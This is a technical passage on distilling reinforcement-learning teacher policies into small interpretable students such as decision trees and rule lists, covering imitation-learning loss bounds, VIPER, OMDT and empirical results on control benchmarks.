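Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which the more faithful of two students earns nothing. With their constants set to $k=9$, $T=30$ and $\alpha=0.5$, an agent starts at position 0 in a row numbered −9 to 9 and has 30 steps. At position −8 it can go down to a prize of 30, and at position 9 there is a prize of 29.5. Position −9 is a dead end with no reward. The episode ends when the agent reaches either prize or the dead end, or when it tries an impossible move, such as going down where there is no way down.

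The teacher goes left eight times and then down, which earns 30. From any position further to the right except position 9, it still walks back to the larger prize. The student can only be one of two policies, "always left" or "always right".

| Student | Moves | Moves on which it disagrees with the teacher | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 10 | 9 | 29.5 |

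The "always left" policy matches the teacher until position −8, where it continues past the way down and into the dead end. The "always right" policy differs from the teacher at every position from 0 to 8, but then reaches the smaller prize.

The identity explains both results. For "always left", the only non-zero term comes from position −8, where the teacher's value is 30 and the Q-value of going left is 0, so the loss is 30. For "always right", the first eight mistakes lose no reward, because the teacher would still have time to walk back and collect 30 if it took over. The ninth mistake, at position 8, leads to the smaller prize and loses 30 − 29.5 = 0.5.

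On a longer row the contrast is sharper. "Always left" is wrong on one move out of $k+1$ and "always right" on $k$ out of $k+1$, while the returns stay at zero and almost the maximum. (The proof by Bastani and colleagues gives the second student an error rate of $1-1/T$, which doesn't match a count of the moves, but the ranking is the same.)

DAgger selects the same student as behavioural cloning here. The teacher's run contains eight states labelled "left" and one labelled "down", so the first student is "always left". Running that student adds ten more states, nine of them labelled "left". Every further round adds the same ten, so DAgger never selects the other student.

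A slightly larger student class fixes this fault. A tree with a single comparison can go down at positions of −8 or below and left everywhere else. It agrees with the teacher in every state that either of them reaches, and earns the full 30. The loss is the same, but minimizing it no longer involves choosing which mistakes to make, because the class now contains a policy that makes none.

### How much loss the guarantees allow

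Ross and colleagues and Bastani and colleagues prove upper limits on the return that a student can lose. The simplest concerns behavioural cloning. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher in a state drawn from the teacher's distribution, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi)\le T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of making a mistake. As long as the student has matched the teacher at every step, it is in a state that the teacher could also have reached, so the chance that it makes a first mistake at some point in the episode is at most $T\varepsilon$. The other factor comes from the reward lost after that mistake, which can be as much as $T$ because the student may then be in unfamiliar states.

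In 500-step cart-pole, a fidelity of 99.9% limits the lost reward to $500^2\times0.001=250$, half the maximum return. At 99.8% the limit is 500, so the guarantee no longer rules out losing everything. This is a worst case, and most students do far better, but Ross and colleagues point out that in some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the episode's length.

Discounting does not remove the problem. Mammadov and colleagues quote a bound by Xu, Li and Yu for discounted returns, where $\varepsilon$ is now the average divergence between the two policies' action probabilities and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step:

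$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi)\le\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000. Even with a divergence of 0.0001, the limit on the difference in return is 283 times the largest one-step reward, which is more than the returns of any two policies can differ by.

For DAgger, the bound follows directly from the identity. Let $u$ be the most that one action different from the teacher's can cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. Each term of the identity is then at most $u$ times the probability that the student disagrees, so a student with disagreement $\varepsilon$ on its own states loses at most $uT\varepsilon$. DAgger's analysis shows that, after enough rounds, at least one of its students satisfies

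$$J(\pi_T)-J(\hat\pi)\le uT\varepsilon_N+O(1), \qquad \varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\hat\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of rounds, $\hat\pi_i$ is the policy that collected the states in round $i$, $\Pi$ is the student class and $\ell$ is the imitation loss, which must be at least as large as the disagreement. The $O(1)$ term doesn't grow with the length of the episode. $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single student in $\Pi$ could have achieved on all the states collected.

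Whether this improves on cloning depends on $u$. If the teacher can recover from any single mistake while losing only 5 points, a disagreement rate of 0.001 over 500 steps reduces the reward by at most $5\times500\times0.001=2.5$. But cart-pole has critical states, in which one wrong push loses nearly all of the remaining reward, so $u$ can be close to 500 and the limit is again about 250.

Bastani and colleagues therefore put the price inside the loss. Their method, Q-DAgger, multiplies the loss in each state by the cost of the worst action there,

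$$w_t(s)=V_t(s)-\min_a Q_t(s,a)$$

and runs DAgger on the result. Writing $\varepsilon^{w}_N$ for the lowest average weighted loss, they show that some student satisfies

$$J(\pi_T)-J(\hat\pi)\le T\varepsilon^{w}_N+\tilde O(1)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The constant $u$ has gone, because each state now has its own price. A student that is accurate in the critical states gets a much better guarantee than one that is equally accurate overall but fails in them.

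This weight ignores which wrong action the student takes. In the row of positions, the worst action at positions 0 to 8 is to try to go down, which ends the episode and forfeits 30 in reward. Each of the nine mistakes of "always right" therefore has a weight of 30, for a total of 270, although together they reduce the reward by 0.5. "Always left" makes one mistake, also with a weight of 30, so Q-DAgger's training loss is still lower for "always left". Only the exact reward lost through the student's action, $V_t(s)-Q_t(s,\pi(s))$, ranks the two policies correctly, and Bastani and colleagues use this quantity when they present the example.

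The guarantees for DAgger and Q-DAgger also assume a convex loss, which roughly means that training can't get stuck in a false optimum. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that decision trees don't satisfy this assumption. For trees, the bounds give a reason to expect that one method should work better than another, but they don't guarantee a particular return.

### Why the error does not go to zero

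All these limits would shrink to a small constant if the error went to zero. A large network's error may come close to zero, but a small tree's usually doesn't, because $\varepsilon_N$ is a minimum over the student class. More rounds and more data give a more precise estimate of that minimum but don't lower it. No tree of depth 2 can follow the slanted border of the cart-pole formula, so the disagreement of such a tree settles at a positive number.

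If the best depth-2 tree disagrees with the teacher in 2% of states, it makes about ten mistakes in a 500-step episode. The same 2% disagreement may have no effect on reward or may end the episode early, depending on where the mistakes occur.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misspecification error, which arises because the student's policy class does not contain the teacher, from two other sources of error. Optimisation error arises when training fails to find the best policy in the class, and finite-sample error arises when there are too few examples. Better algorithms and more data reduce these two errors but not misspecification error. Much of the earlier theory assumed that the class contains the teacher, which is reasonable when a network imitates another network but not when the student is deliberately small.

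### Finding the best student when none matches the teacher

The bounds so far compare the student with the teacher. Someone who has decided on a tree of depth 3 needs instead a guarantee that training finds a tree nearly as good as the best one of that depth.

In ordinary classification, choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample is close to the best possible strategy, whether or not any available classifier is perfect (Li, 2025, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*). Control is harder because the learner has to explore and each error affects what happens later.

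In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure how much worse a student trained by cloning can be than the best student. They include distilling a strong teacher into a weaker student among the cases their theory covers. They compare the distributions of whole episodes that policies produce, using the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If this distance is small, the two policies earn similar returns under any reward function whose total over an episode is bounded.

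If the class of student policies contains the teacher, cloning with the logarithmic loss (cross-entropy on the teacher's sampled actions) has an error that shrinks as episodes accumulate, however long the episodes are. Otherwise, the same method can choose a student whose squared distance from the teacher is larger than the best student's by a factor proportional to the episode's length. The factor can be infinite if students may give zero probability to an action that the teacher takes, as a deterministic tree does whenever it disagrees with the teacher.

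A student policy can make fewer errors than another and still earn less reward. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 episodes with 100 steps each, one student chooses the wrong action at every step of 10 episodes and makes no errors in the other 990. Another makes a single wrong action in each of 900 episodes. The second student has the lower per-step loss, with 900 wrong actions compared with 1,000. But if one wrong action is enough to ruin an episode, the second student ruins 900 episodes and the first ruins only 10.

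Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no choice of per-step loss avoids this factor, and their proof extends to some methods that run the student during training. The proof uses an artificial task in which the best student is already extremely close to the teacher, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect is for an ordinary tree. They also describe an estimator that avoids the factor, but it compares the probabilities of whole episodes under every pair of candidate policies, which is impractical for large policy classes. None of these methods uses the reward. The reward is usually available in distillation for control, so a designer can also avoid the problem by using it.

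Finding a good student can be hard even when the teacher's Q-values are known. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues present a result by Jia and colleagues about tasks with $H$ steps and two actions, where the student class excludes the teacher and can have any size $C$ up to $2^H$. In the worst of these tasks, finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of queries proportional to $C$, whether the queries return the teacher's exact Q-values or the outcomes of simulated actions. This is about as much work as testing the students one by one, and with 20 steps there can be about a million of them. No method can therefore guarantee an efficient search on every task, though cart-pole and similar tasks have far more structure than the tasks constructed for this result.

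Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose a sufficient condition, reward-agnostic policy completeness, that does not require the student to match the teacher's actions. For any starting policy in the class, it compares the improvement from choosing the best action freely in every state with the best improvement that a policy in the class can make, both averaged over the teacher's states. If the difference $\epsilon_\Pi$ is small for every starting policy and every plausible reward function, their algorithm's loss from misspecification is at most $H\epsilon_\Pi$, which grows linearly with the episode length $H$ rather than with its square.

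They also question whether a limited student should practise from the states the teacher visits. A humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to reach that point, so the practice is wasted. In one of their mazes, the learner can't reach the goal with the highest reward, and the best it can do is head for a different one. They prove that it helps to practise from a broader set of states, including those that the best available student would visit. By the same reasoning, a tree that uses some of its few comparisons to copy the teacher in states the tree can't reach has fewer left for the states it can reach.

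When the student reads fewer variables than the teacher, randomness in the environment also matters. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, study teachers that see the true state of a simulated robot and students that have to infer it from observations. They define the decodability error $\varepsilon_h$ as the average probability that the best guess of the true state at step $h$ is wrong. A student that draws a state according to its beliefs and takes the teacher's action there loses at most

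$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h$$

when the total return lies between 0 and 1. If the best guess is right 99.9% of the time over 100 steps, the student can lose up to 20% of the maximum return.

If the environment is deterministic, past observations gradually reveal the true state, and the error can become small. But random disturbances keep creating new uncertainty, so some error always remains. In experiments on simulated walking, adding more noise to the motors made distillation perform increasingly worse relative to ordinary reinforcement learning.

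### What common distillation losses optimise

Many distillation methods update the student by gradient steps, which are small changes to its parameters that reduce a loss. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) shows which quantity each of the usual updates actually improves when the student gives each action a probability.

| Method | Who acts during training | What the updates optimise |
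|---|---|---|
| Teacher-driven distillation | Teacher | Cross-entropy on the teacher's states |
| On-policy distillation | Student | No single quantity |
| On-policy distillation with a correction | Student | Total cross-entropy on the student's own states |
| Entropy-regularised distillation | Student | How probable the teacher finds the student's actions |
| Teacher's value as a reward | Student | Return |

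The entry for on-policy distillation is surprising, because the method looks like ordinary training on the student's own states. But changing the student's parameters has two effects. It changes the action in each state, and it changes which states come up. The usual update takes only the first into account. If $\ell(\tau)$ is the total loss over an episode $\tau$ and $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, the full gradient is

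$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

and on-policy distillation leaves out the second part. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that what remains is not the gradient of any function.

If the student has a separate entry for every state, this doesn't prevent training from converging to the teacher. Training can fail to converge when the student can't distinguish some states and the designer adds the environment's reward to the updates. In a small example with two states that share a parameter, the student's policy oscillates forever. An interpretable student that merges states and trains on a mixture of imitation and reward meets both conditions.

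Including the missing part restores convergence, but the new objective biases the student toward states where it agrees with the teacher, whether or not those states yield reward. Because the loss adds up over the episode, a student could also reduce it by ending the episode early.

In 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, students that trained on the states they visited themselves reached the teacher's return in a third as many steps, on average, as students that trained on the states the teacher visited. The students could represent the teacher's policy exactly, so the experiment measures how fast they learn, not how much reward a small student would lose.

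Even a student with enough capacity to copy the teacher perfectly can lose return by becoming more accurate, if the teacher is bad enough in some states. Czarnecki and colleagues corrupted a teacher by changing its preferred action in a quarter of the states it visited. The students' return rose at first as they became more like the teacher, then fell as they began to copy its wrong decisions too. The methods that copy the teacher completely ended at about 2 to 4 points. Adding the true reward raised this to about 6.5, and imitating the teacher only in states where the teacher's value exceeded the student's gave about 7.

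Of the methods in the table, only the last optimises the return. It gives the student the reward

$$\hat r_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

at each step, where $V$ is the teacher's value function. Over an episode the values cancel, as they did in the derivation of the identity, and leave the student's return minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. The expected reward for an action is exactly the teacher's advantage, the negative of one term in the identity. A student that maximises it therefore minimises the true loss, with the right states and the right prices.

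Czarnecki and colleagues tested this in a corridor with a reward of +1 at one end and −1 at the other. With an optimal teacher, the student learned fastest by plain copying. With a teacher that always walked towards the −1, every copying method failed, while the value-based reward still led the student to the +1 end, even though the value function was also misleading. However, the value-based reward requires the student to learn by trial and error again, which is difficult for a decision tree or a program. That difficulty is what made copying attractive.

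## How much reward is lost in practice?

Some copies earn as much as the network they imitate, and others earn almost nothing. The loss has two parts with different causes. Let $\pi^*_\Pi$ be the policy with the highest return in the student class $\Pi$, and $\hat\pi$ the student that imitation actually produces. Then

$$J(\pi_T)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi_T)-J(\pi^*_\Pi)}_{\text{size cost}}+\underbrace{J(\pi^*_\Pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{imitation cost}}$$

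The reward lost to the size limit is the teacher's reward minus the reward of the best student within that limit. The reward lost to imitation is the best student's reward minus the reward of the student that training produces. In the row of positions from the previous section, the teacher earns 30, the better student earns 29.5 and imitation produces the one that earns 0, so 0.5 is lost to the size limit and 29.5 to imitation. The loss from the size limit can be negative if the teacher is not optimal, but the loss from imitation can't be, because no student within the limit earns more than the best one.

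A designer needs a larger student or better input variables when much of the reward is lost because of the limit on the student's size. Neither is necessary if the loss comes from imitation, because a good student of the same size exists. Most studies report only the total loss, since finding the best student is itself hard.

### Formulas that lose almost everything

The worst published results are in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*. Landajuela and colleagues recorded the actions of trained networks on eight control tasks, fitted formulas to those actions by symbolic regression, and ran the formulas for 1,000 test episodes. On cart-pole, where a good controller earns about 1,000 in their version, the formula earned 212. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the formulas earned 47. MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out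 of a valley, was the only task where little reward was lost. The average reward over the eight tasks was 0.07 on a common scale from 0 to 1.

The formulas' small size can't explain this loss. In the same study, short formulas found by optimizing reward directly did better on average than seven reinforcement learning algorithms that train networks. Good short formulas therefore exist for these tasks, but regression failed to find them.

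But this result came from the weakest form of imitation, behavioural cloning with an error measure that weighted every state equally. It is a good argument against plain regression on a teacher's recorded behaviour. We can infer little from it about DAgger, or about methods that give more weight to mistakes that lose more reward.

Even plain copying sometimes works. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) also used only the teacher's own states and an unweighted loss. On cart-pole, a tree with three comparisons earned the maximum reward of 200, the same as a network with 38,531 parameters.

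Part of the contrast comes from the length of the test. Dahlin and colleagues stopped each episode after 200 steps, while the failed formula of Landajuela and colleagues averaged 212 in a much longer test. A policy that slowly drifts towards the edge of the track can get a perfect score on the short version and still fail badly on the long one. Scores from different versions of cart-pole can't be compared directly, and a perfect score on the 200-step version is weak evidence that a copy has lost nothing.

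### Computing the best small tree

Measuring the two sources of lost reward separately requires finding the best student. Vos and Verwer do this for decision trees with OMDT (optimal Markov decision process decision trees). They write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints where only some variables have to be whole numbers.

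The starting point is a standard way to solve a decision process without any limit on the policy. Let $x_{s,a}$ count how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with a visit at step $t$ counting as $\gamma^t$. If $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $p_0(s)$ the probability of starting in $s$, the program is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,r(s,a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_a x_{s,a}=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}\ \text{ for every } s$$

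The objective is the discounted return. The constraint requires the number of times the agent acts in a state to equal the number of times it starts there or arrives from another state.

Vos and Verwer then add constraints that force the policy to be a tree of a fixed depth:

1. Each comparison in the tree uses exactly one variable and one threshold.
2. Those choices determine whether each state goes left or right at each comparison, and so which leaf it reaches.
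3. Each leaf has exactly one action.
4. The count $x_{s,a}$ must be zero unless $a$ is the action of the leaf that $s$ reaches.

For the last condition they use $x_{s,a}\le \pi_{s,a}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\pi_{s,a}$ is 1 if the tree takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. With their discount factor of 0.99, the limit for a permitted action is 100. This is the highest possible discounted count, reached by an agent that stays in one state forever and always takes the same action, so the constraint never restricts an action the tree takes.

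This formulation avoids both faults of imitation described in the previous section. The counts $x$ come from the tree itself, so each state is weighted by how often the tree visits it, and the program scores each action by reward rather than by agreement with a teacher.

The solver keeps the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the reward that any tree of that size could get. Vos and Verwer count the tree as optimal when its reward is less than 0.01% from that limit. They estimate that there are between $10^{10}$ and $10^{30}$ possible trees of depth 3, depending on the task, which is too many to try one by one.

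However, the program needs the transition probabilities of every state, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Vos and Verwer tested 13 tasks with between 16 and 2,424 states and allowed two hours for each. The smallest task took two seconds, but six tasks ran out of time before the solver could prove that its tree was the best.

### How the loss divides

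Vos and Verwer used VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' version of Q-DAgger for decision trees, as the imitator. They first solved each task exactly and gave VIPER the true Q-values, so its teacher was optimal. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. All trees have depth 3, which allows up to seven comparisons and eight leaves.

| Task | VIPER | OMDT | Size cost | Imitation cost |
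|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation, blackjack, inventory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic lights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Computer network 1 | 0.88 | 0.92 | at most 0.08 | at least 0.04 |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 0.57 | 0.70 | at most 0.30 | at least 0.13 |
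| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.19 | 0.68 | at most 0.32 | at least 0.49 |
| Tiger and antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 | at most 0.48 | at least 0.62 |
| Computer network 2 | 0.59 | 0.58 | at most 0.41 | unknown |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 | at most 0.20 | unknown |

The last six rows are tasks without a proof that the best known tree is optimal. A better tree may exist for each, which would lower the estimated loss from limiting the tree's size and raise the estimated loss from imitation. VIPER produced the best known tree for the last two tasks.

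In eight of the 13 tasks, the best tree scores at least 0.92, so a tree with seven comparisons earns nearly as much reward as an unrestricted policy. The best tree scores 1.00 on the inventory task, even though its eight leaves limit it to at most eight of the 100 possible actions. Copying a policy exactly takes a much larger tree than matching its reward. On the 3D navigation task, a tree needs 68 comparisons to reproduce the optimal policy in every state, while OMDT's tree earns the same return with seven.

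On the seven tasks where the solver proved its tree optimal, the average loss is 0.01 from limiting tree size and 0.16 from imitation. The 0.01 is probably too low for the full set, because the solver tends to finish on the easier problems, and the loss from limiting size could be much higher on the other six. Direct optimisation doesn't always beat imitation. Vos and Verwer count OMDT as the winner on 11 of the 13 tasks, but three of those are ties. After five minutes it was behind VIPER on several tasks, including tic-tac-toe, where it was still far behind after two hours.

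XOR accounts for more than half of the total reward lost to imitation on the seven tasks, but it is a special case. The agent gains a point for choosing the action given by an XOR function and loses one for any mistake. With two variables, the function gives one action when exactly one of them is high and the other action otherwise. Any single comparison leaves both groups about evenly mixed between the two actions, so CART, which chooses one split at a time, has no basis for choosing the right one. But the best depth-3 tree scores 1.00, so it must agree with the teacher almost everywhere, and a student that minimised disagreement perfectly would have found an equally good tree. VIPER lost reward here because its tree-growing routine is greedy, not because of the imitation objective. On the other six tasks, the average reward lost to imitation is 0.07.

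### Comparisons spent on places the tree never reaches

Frozen lake looks more like a real objective mismatch. The agent must cross a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into holes, but it often slips. If it tries to go up, for instance, it goes left, up or right with equal probability.

Vos and Verwer plotted the paths of 10,000 runs on the 12×12 grid. The optimal teacher often passes through the right-hand part of the lake, and VIPER's tree uses some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher there. But the tree almost never gets that far, because it falls into holes on the left, where it has too few leaves to avoid them. OMDT's tree uses its leaves on the states it actually visits and scores 0.68, compared with 0.19 for VIPER's.

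DAgger, which VIPER builds on, does not prevent this, because it keeps the teacher's states in the data and labels every state with the teacher's action. The best action on the left side of the lake for an agent that can handle the right side later may be a poor one for an agent that can't.

Vos and Verwer conclude that more running time would not help VIPER, because the problem is inherent in imitation. The plotted paths support this, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause, because VIPER still grows its trees greedily, as it did on XOR. Fitting an optimal tree to the same teacher labels would show how much of the gap remains when the fitting is perfect, but the study didn't do this.

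The split also has not been measured outside small, fully specified problems. For a walking robot, for example, nobody can list the transition probabilities for every state. For larger tasks, the evidence is about fidelity and return, which often rise and fall together but sometimes do not.

### Large and small differences in fidelity

Fidelity predicts return well when the students range from poor to nearly exact. On MountainCar, Dahlin and colleagues found that deeper trees agreed with the network in more states, and that trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly exceeded its reward. On a car-racing game with 12 actions, trees of depth 16 reached near-perfect agreement on each track and drove as well as the network. Kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current state with stored examples, were useless at about 60% agreement and matched the network once their agreement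 was perfect.

This relationship is unusually close in the racing task. The car always starts from the same point on the same track, so a student that makes almost no errors can nearly retrace the teacher's laps.

When every student is very accurate, differences in fidelity do little to predict which one controls best. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, cites an experiment on simulated traffic in which the largest trees had over 99.9% accuracy, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

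The original experiment, in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020), is less dramatic. It copied two hand-written driving controllers rather than neural networks. One was a decision tree with 39 leaves, so another tree could copy it exactly. The other included a feedback rule that no finite tree can reproduce, and the accuracy of its copies levelled off at about 97.5%. The researchers grew large trees, pruned them to several sizes and tested each one for 100 driving episodes of up to 1,000 steps, counting collisions and traffic jams as failures.

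Across most tree sizes, copies of the first controller failed once or twice on average, and copies of the second failed three or four times. With so few failures, a twofold difference may be only one or two crashes, which could easily be chance. Bewley and colleagues say that the results broadly follow accuracy, and only suggest that smaller trees may drive more smoothly because they change speed less often.

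The more solid finding is that most of the mistakes were harmless. If the test runs had 11 vehicles, as the training runs did, 100 full episodes contain about 1.1 million decisions. A tree with 99.9% accuracy would differ from the controller on about 1,100 of them, and only a handful of these differences can have ended in a failure. The choice of inputs, however, did ruin some copies. Trees given the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but no information about junctions, could not drive at all.

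Bewley's other example is a Mario game, for which Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a network into soft decision trees. Each branching point in a soft tree weighs all the inputs and sends the decision left or right with some probability. Bewley reports that as the trees grew, their reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and that going from depth 6 to depth 7 doubled the tree's size without improving its reward. Bewley takes this as a sign that optimising fidelity differs from optimising reward. It may be, but the reward could also have levelled off because the trees were too small to do better, and the best soft tree for this game is unknown. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, copied policies into sets of rules and then refined the rules in the environment.

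### Whether the student can recover

A level of fidelity that is good enough in one task can be disastrous in another. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) copies networks into ordered lists of if-then rules, written in the logic programming language Prolog. The first rule whose conditions hold determines the action. The method divides each variable into $B$ ranges, so a higher $B$ allows finer rules.

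Garrido-Merchán trained 15 networks on cart-pole, 15 on Acrobot and five on LunarLander. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip up to a certain height, and in LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land softly. The table shows the lists fitted with DAgger. The returns are averages over the middle half of the training runs, and the rule counts are approximate.

| Task | Rules, $B=2$ | Return | Rules, $B=12$ | Return | Teacher's return |
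|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 12 | −87 | 85 | −85 | −84 |
| Cart-pole | 9 | 210 | 120 | 480 | 490 |
| LunarLander | 20 | −201 | 300 | 155 | 221 |

Fidelity and return generally rise together. By $B=8$, the lists for Acrobot and cart-pole agreed with the network in more than 95% of its states, and their returns ended close to the network's. On LunarLander, agreement levelled off near 78%, and a 66-point gap in return remained.

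The nine-rule list for cart-pole agreed with the network in about 90% of states and read like a textbook controller, pushing towards the side the pole leans to. But it earned less than half of the network's return, because small errors build up over 500 steps. Increasing $B$ from 3 to 4 raised fidelity on cart-pole but lowered the return. Garrido-Merchán thinks the thresholds at $B=4$ happened to fall in bad places along the border between the two actions.

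Mistakes matter much less on Acrobot, where a badly timed push loses a little time but the pendulum can swing again. Lists fitted only to the teacher's states did almost as well there as lists fitted with DAgger. Mistakes are also easy to recover from on MountainCar, which may be why plain regression produced a working formula there but failed on the other tasks.

On LunarLander, the lists fitted without DAgger crashed at every setting, with returns between −467 and −240, even as their agreement with the network rose with $B$. That agreement was measured on the states the network visits, and the falling spacecraft was no longer in those states. Bewley distinguishes fidelity on the teacher's states, on the student's own states, and on a chosen set of important states. When a student can't get back to the teacher's states, only the last two matter much for its return.

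### Why more variables make copying harder

Garrido-Merchán attributes the gap on LunarLander to its eight variables (cart-pole has four and Acrobot six) and supports this with a proof about slanted borders. Divide each of $d$ variables into $B$ equal ranges, which gives $B^d$ cells, each filling a share $1/B^d$ of the space. A rule list built on these ranges takes one action per cell. If the teacher's border between two actions is a slanted plane, it cuts through about $B^{d-1}$ cells, and in a typical one of these the list must be wrong on some fixed fraction of the cell. With states spread evenly, the disagreement is therefore roughly

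$$B^{d-1}\times\frac{1}{B^d}=\frac{1}{B}$$

up to a constant. Halving the disagreement means doubling $B$, which multiplies the number of cells on the border by $2^{d-1}$. That is a factor of 8 with four variables and 128 with eight.

This limits how closely a list of a given size can copy the network, but not how much reward it can earn. A list could act differently from the network and land just as well, much as the tree with seven comparisons matched the reward of a policy that takes 68 to copy. Nobody has computed the best list of 300 rules for LunarLander, so we don't know whether the 66 points were lost because the list is too small or because it was built to imitate the network rather than to maximize reward.

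The rule lists also did worse than trees. Averaged over all settings of $B$, they earned 79 points less than CART trees on cart-pole and 76 less than an adapted version of VIPER, and they scored lower in all 15 runs. Garrido-Merchán blames the form of the lists, which can't share conditions between rules as a tree does between branches. This can't be the whole explanation, because any tree can be rewritten as a rule list with one rule per leaf. The lists' smaller average size and the fitting procedure, which built each rule greedily from at most a few conditions, probably both contributed.

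### When the teacher is the one at fault

If the teacher makes mistakes, a less faithful student can earn more reward than a more faithful one. Garrido-Merchán tested this on KeyDoor, a grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. KeyDoor has only 16,944 reachable states, so every return can be calculated exactly.

With well-trained networks, a list of six rules disagreed with the network's preferred action in 5% of the states reached by following those actions. For this much disagreement, the standard worst-case bound allows a loss of about 994, although the best possible return in the task is 0.812. The list instead gained 0.073 and reached that maximum in all 15 runs. Wherever it disagreed, its action was at least as good as the network's. The imitation cost was zero and the size cost was negative.

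Garrido-Merchán also stopped the training of 15 networks early. These networks' preferred actions earned a return of only about 0.24. The rule lists copied from them disagreed with the networks in 29% of states and earned 0.60. Garrido-Merchán then edited the rules, keeping only edits that raised the return. Disagreement rose to 32%, and the return reached the maximum in 14 of the 15 runs.

One of the rules' conditions gives the direction of the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal. A hand-written search program computes this direction, and the networks did not have that help. Some of the improvement over the teacher must come from this program, since a rule that follows the shortest path to the key can't take a wrong turn.

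In DoorKey, a larger version of the puzzle, such inputs mattered more than fidelity. Garrido-Merchán fitted all the students on an 8×8 grid, where the rule lists agreed with the network in 91% of states and trees with similar inputs agreed in 99%. Their returns were close, at 0.95 and 0.97. On a 16×16 grid not used for fitting, the lists earned 0.99 and the trees 0.97 and 0.98. Other trees, which took each object's coordinates as inputs, had more than 350 leaves and earned at most 0.61 on the 8×8 grid. They earned nothing on the 16×16 grid, because a rule about column 5 means something different when the grid changes size.

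## Can the copying loss take account of what mistakes cost?

Many trained teachers come with Q-values, and several methods use them to give harmful mistakes more weight than harmless ones. These methods can produce smaller or better students, but most estimate the harm of a mistake as if the teacher took control immediately afterwards, so they can greatly underestimate the loss when the student keeps making mistakes.

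### How VIPER weights its examples

VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues, collects data like DAgger but weights it before fitting each tree:

1. In each round, collect states and label them with the teacher's actions, as in DAgger. The teacher acts in the first round and the latest tree in every later one.
2. Give each state Q-DAgger's weight, $w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$.
3. Draw a new training set at random from all the examples so far, picking each with a probability proportional to its weight.
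4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.
5. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best.

The random draw means standard tree software needs no changes, because an example that appears three times in the training set affects the tree as much as one whose loss is tripled.

Suppose the record for cart-pole holds 100 states of three kinds. The Q-values are expected numbers of further steps.

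| Pole | Examples | Q(left) | Q(right) | Weight | Expected share of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly upright, leaning left | 90 | 450 | 449 | 1 | 16% |
| Leaning 5 degrees right | 9 | 380 | 400 | 20 | 32% |
| Leaning 11 degrees right | 1 | 2 | 300 | 298 | 52% |

Now suppose a small tree has to put the eleven-degree state in the same leaf as 20 of the nearly upright ones. Without weights, the leaf has 20 votes for "left" and one for "right", so the tree pushes left and loses 298 steps in the eleven-degree state. With weights, "right" has 298 votes to 20, so the tree pushes right and loses one step in each of the 20 nearly upright states. But copies of a single example now make up about half of the training set, so the tree depends heavily on that one state being typical.

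Cart-pole has only two actions, so the worst action is the only wrong one, and the weight equals the cost of a mistake. With three or more actions, the weight overstates the cost of milder mistakes, as in the row of positions.

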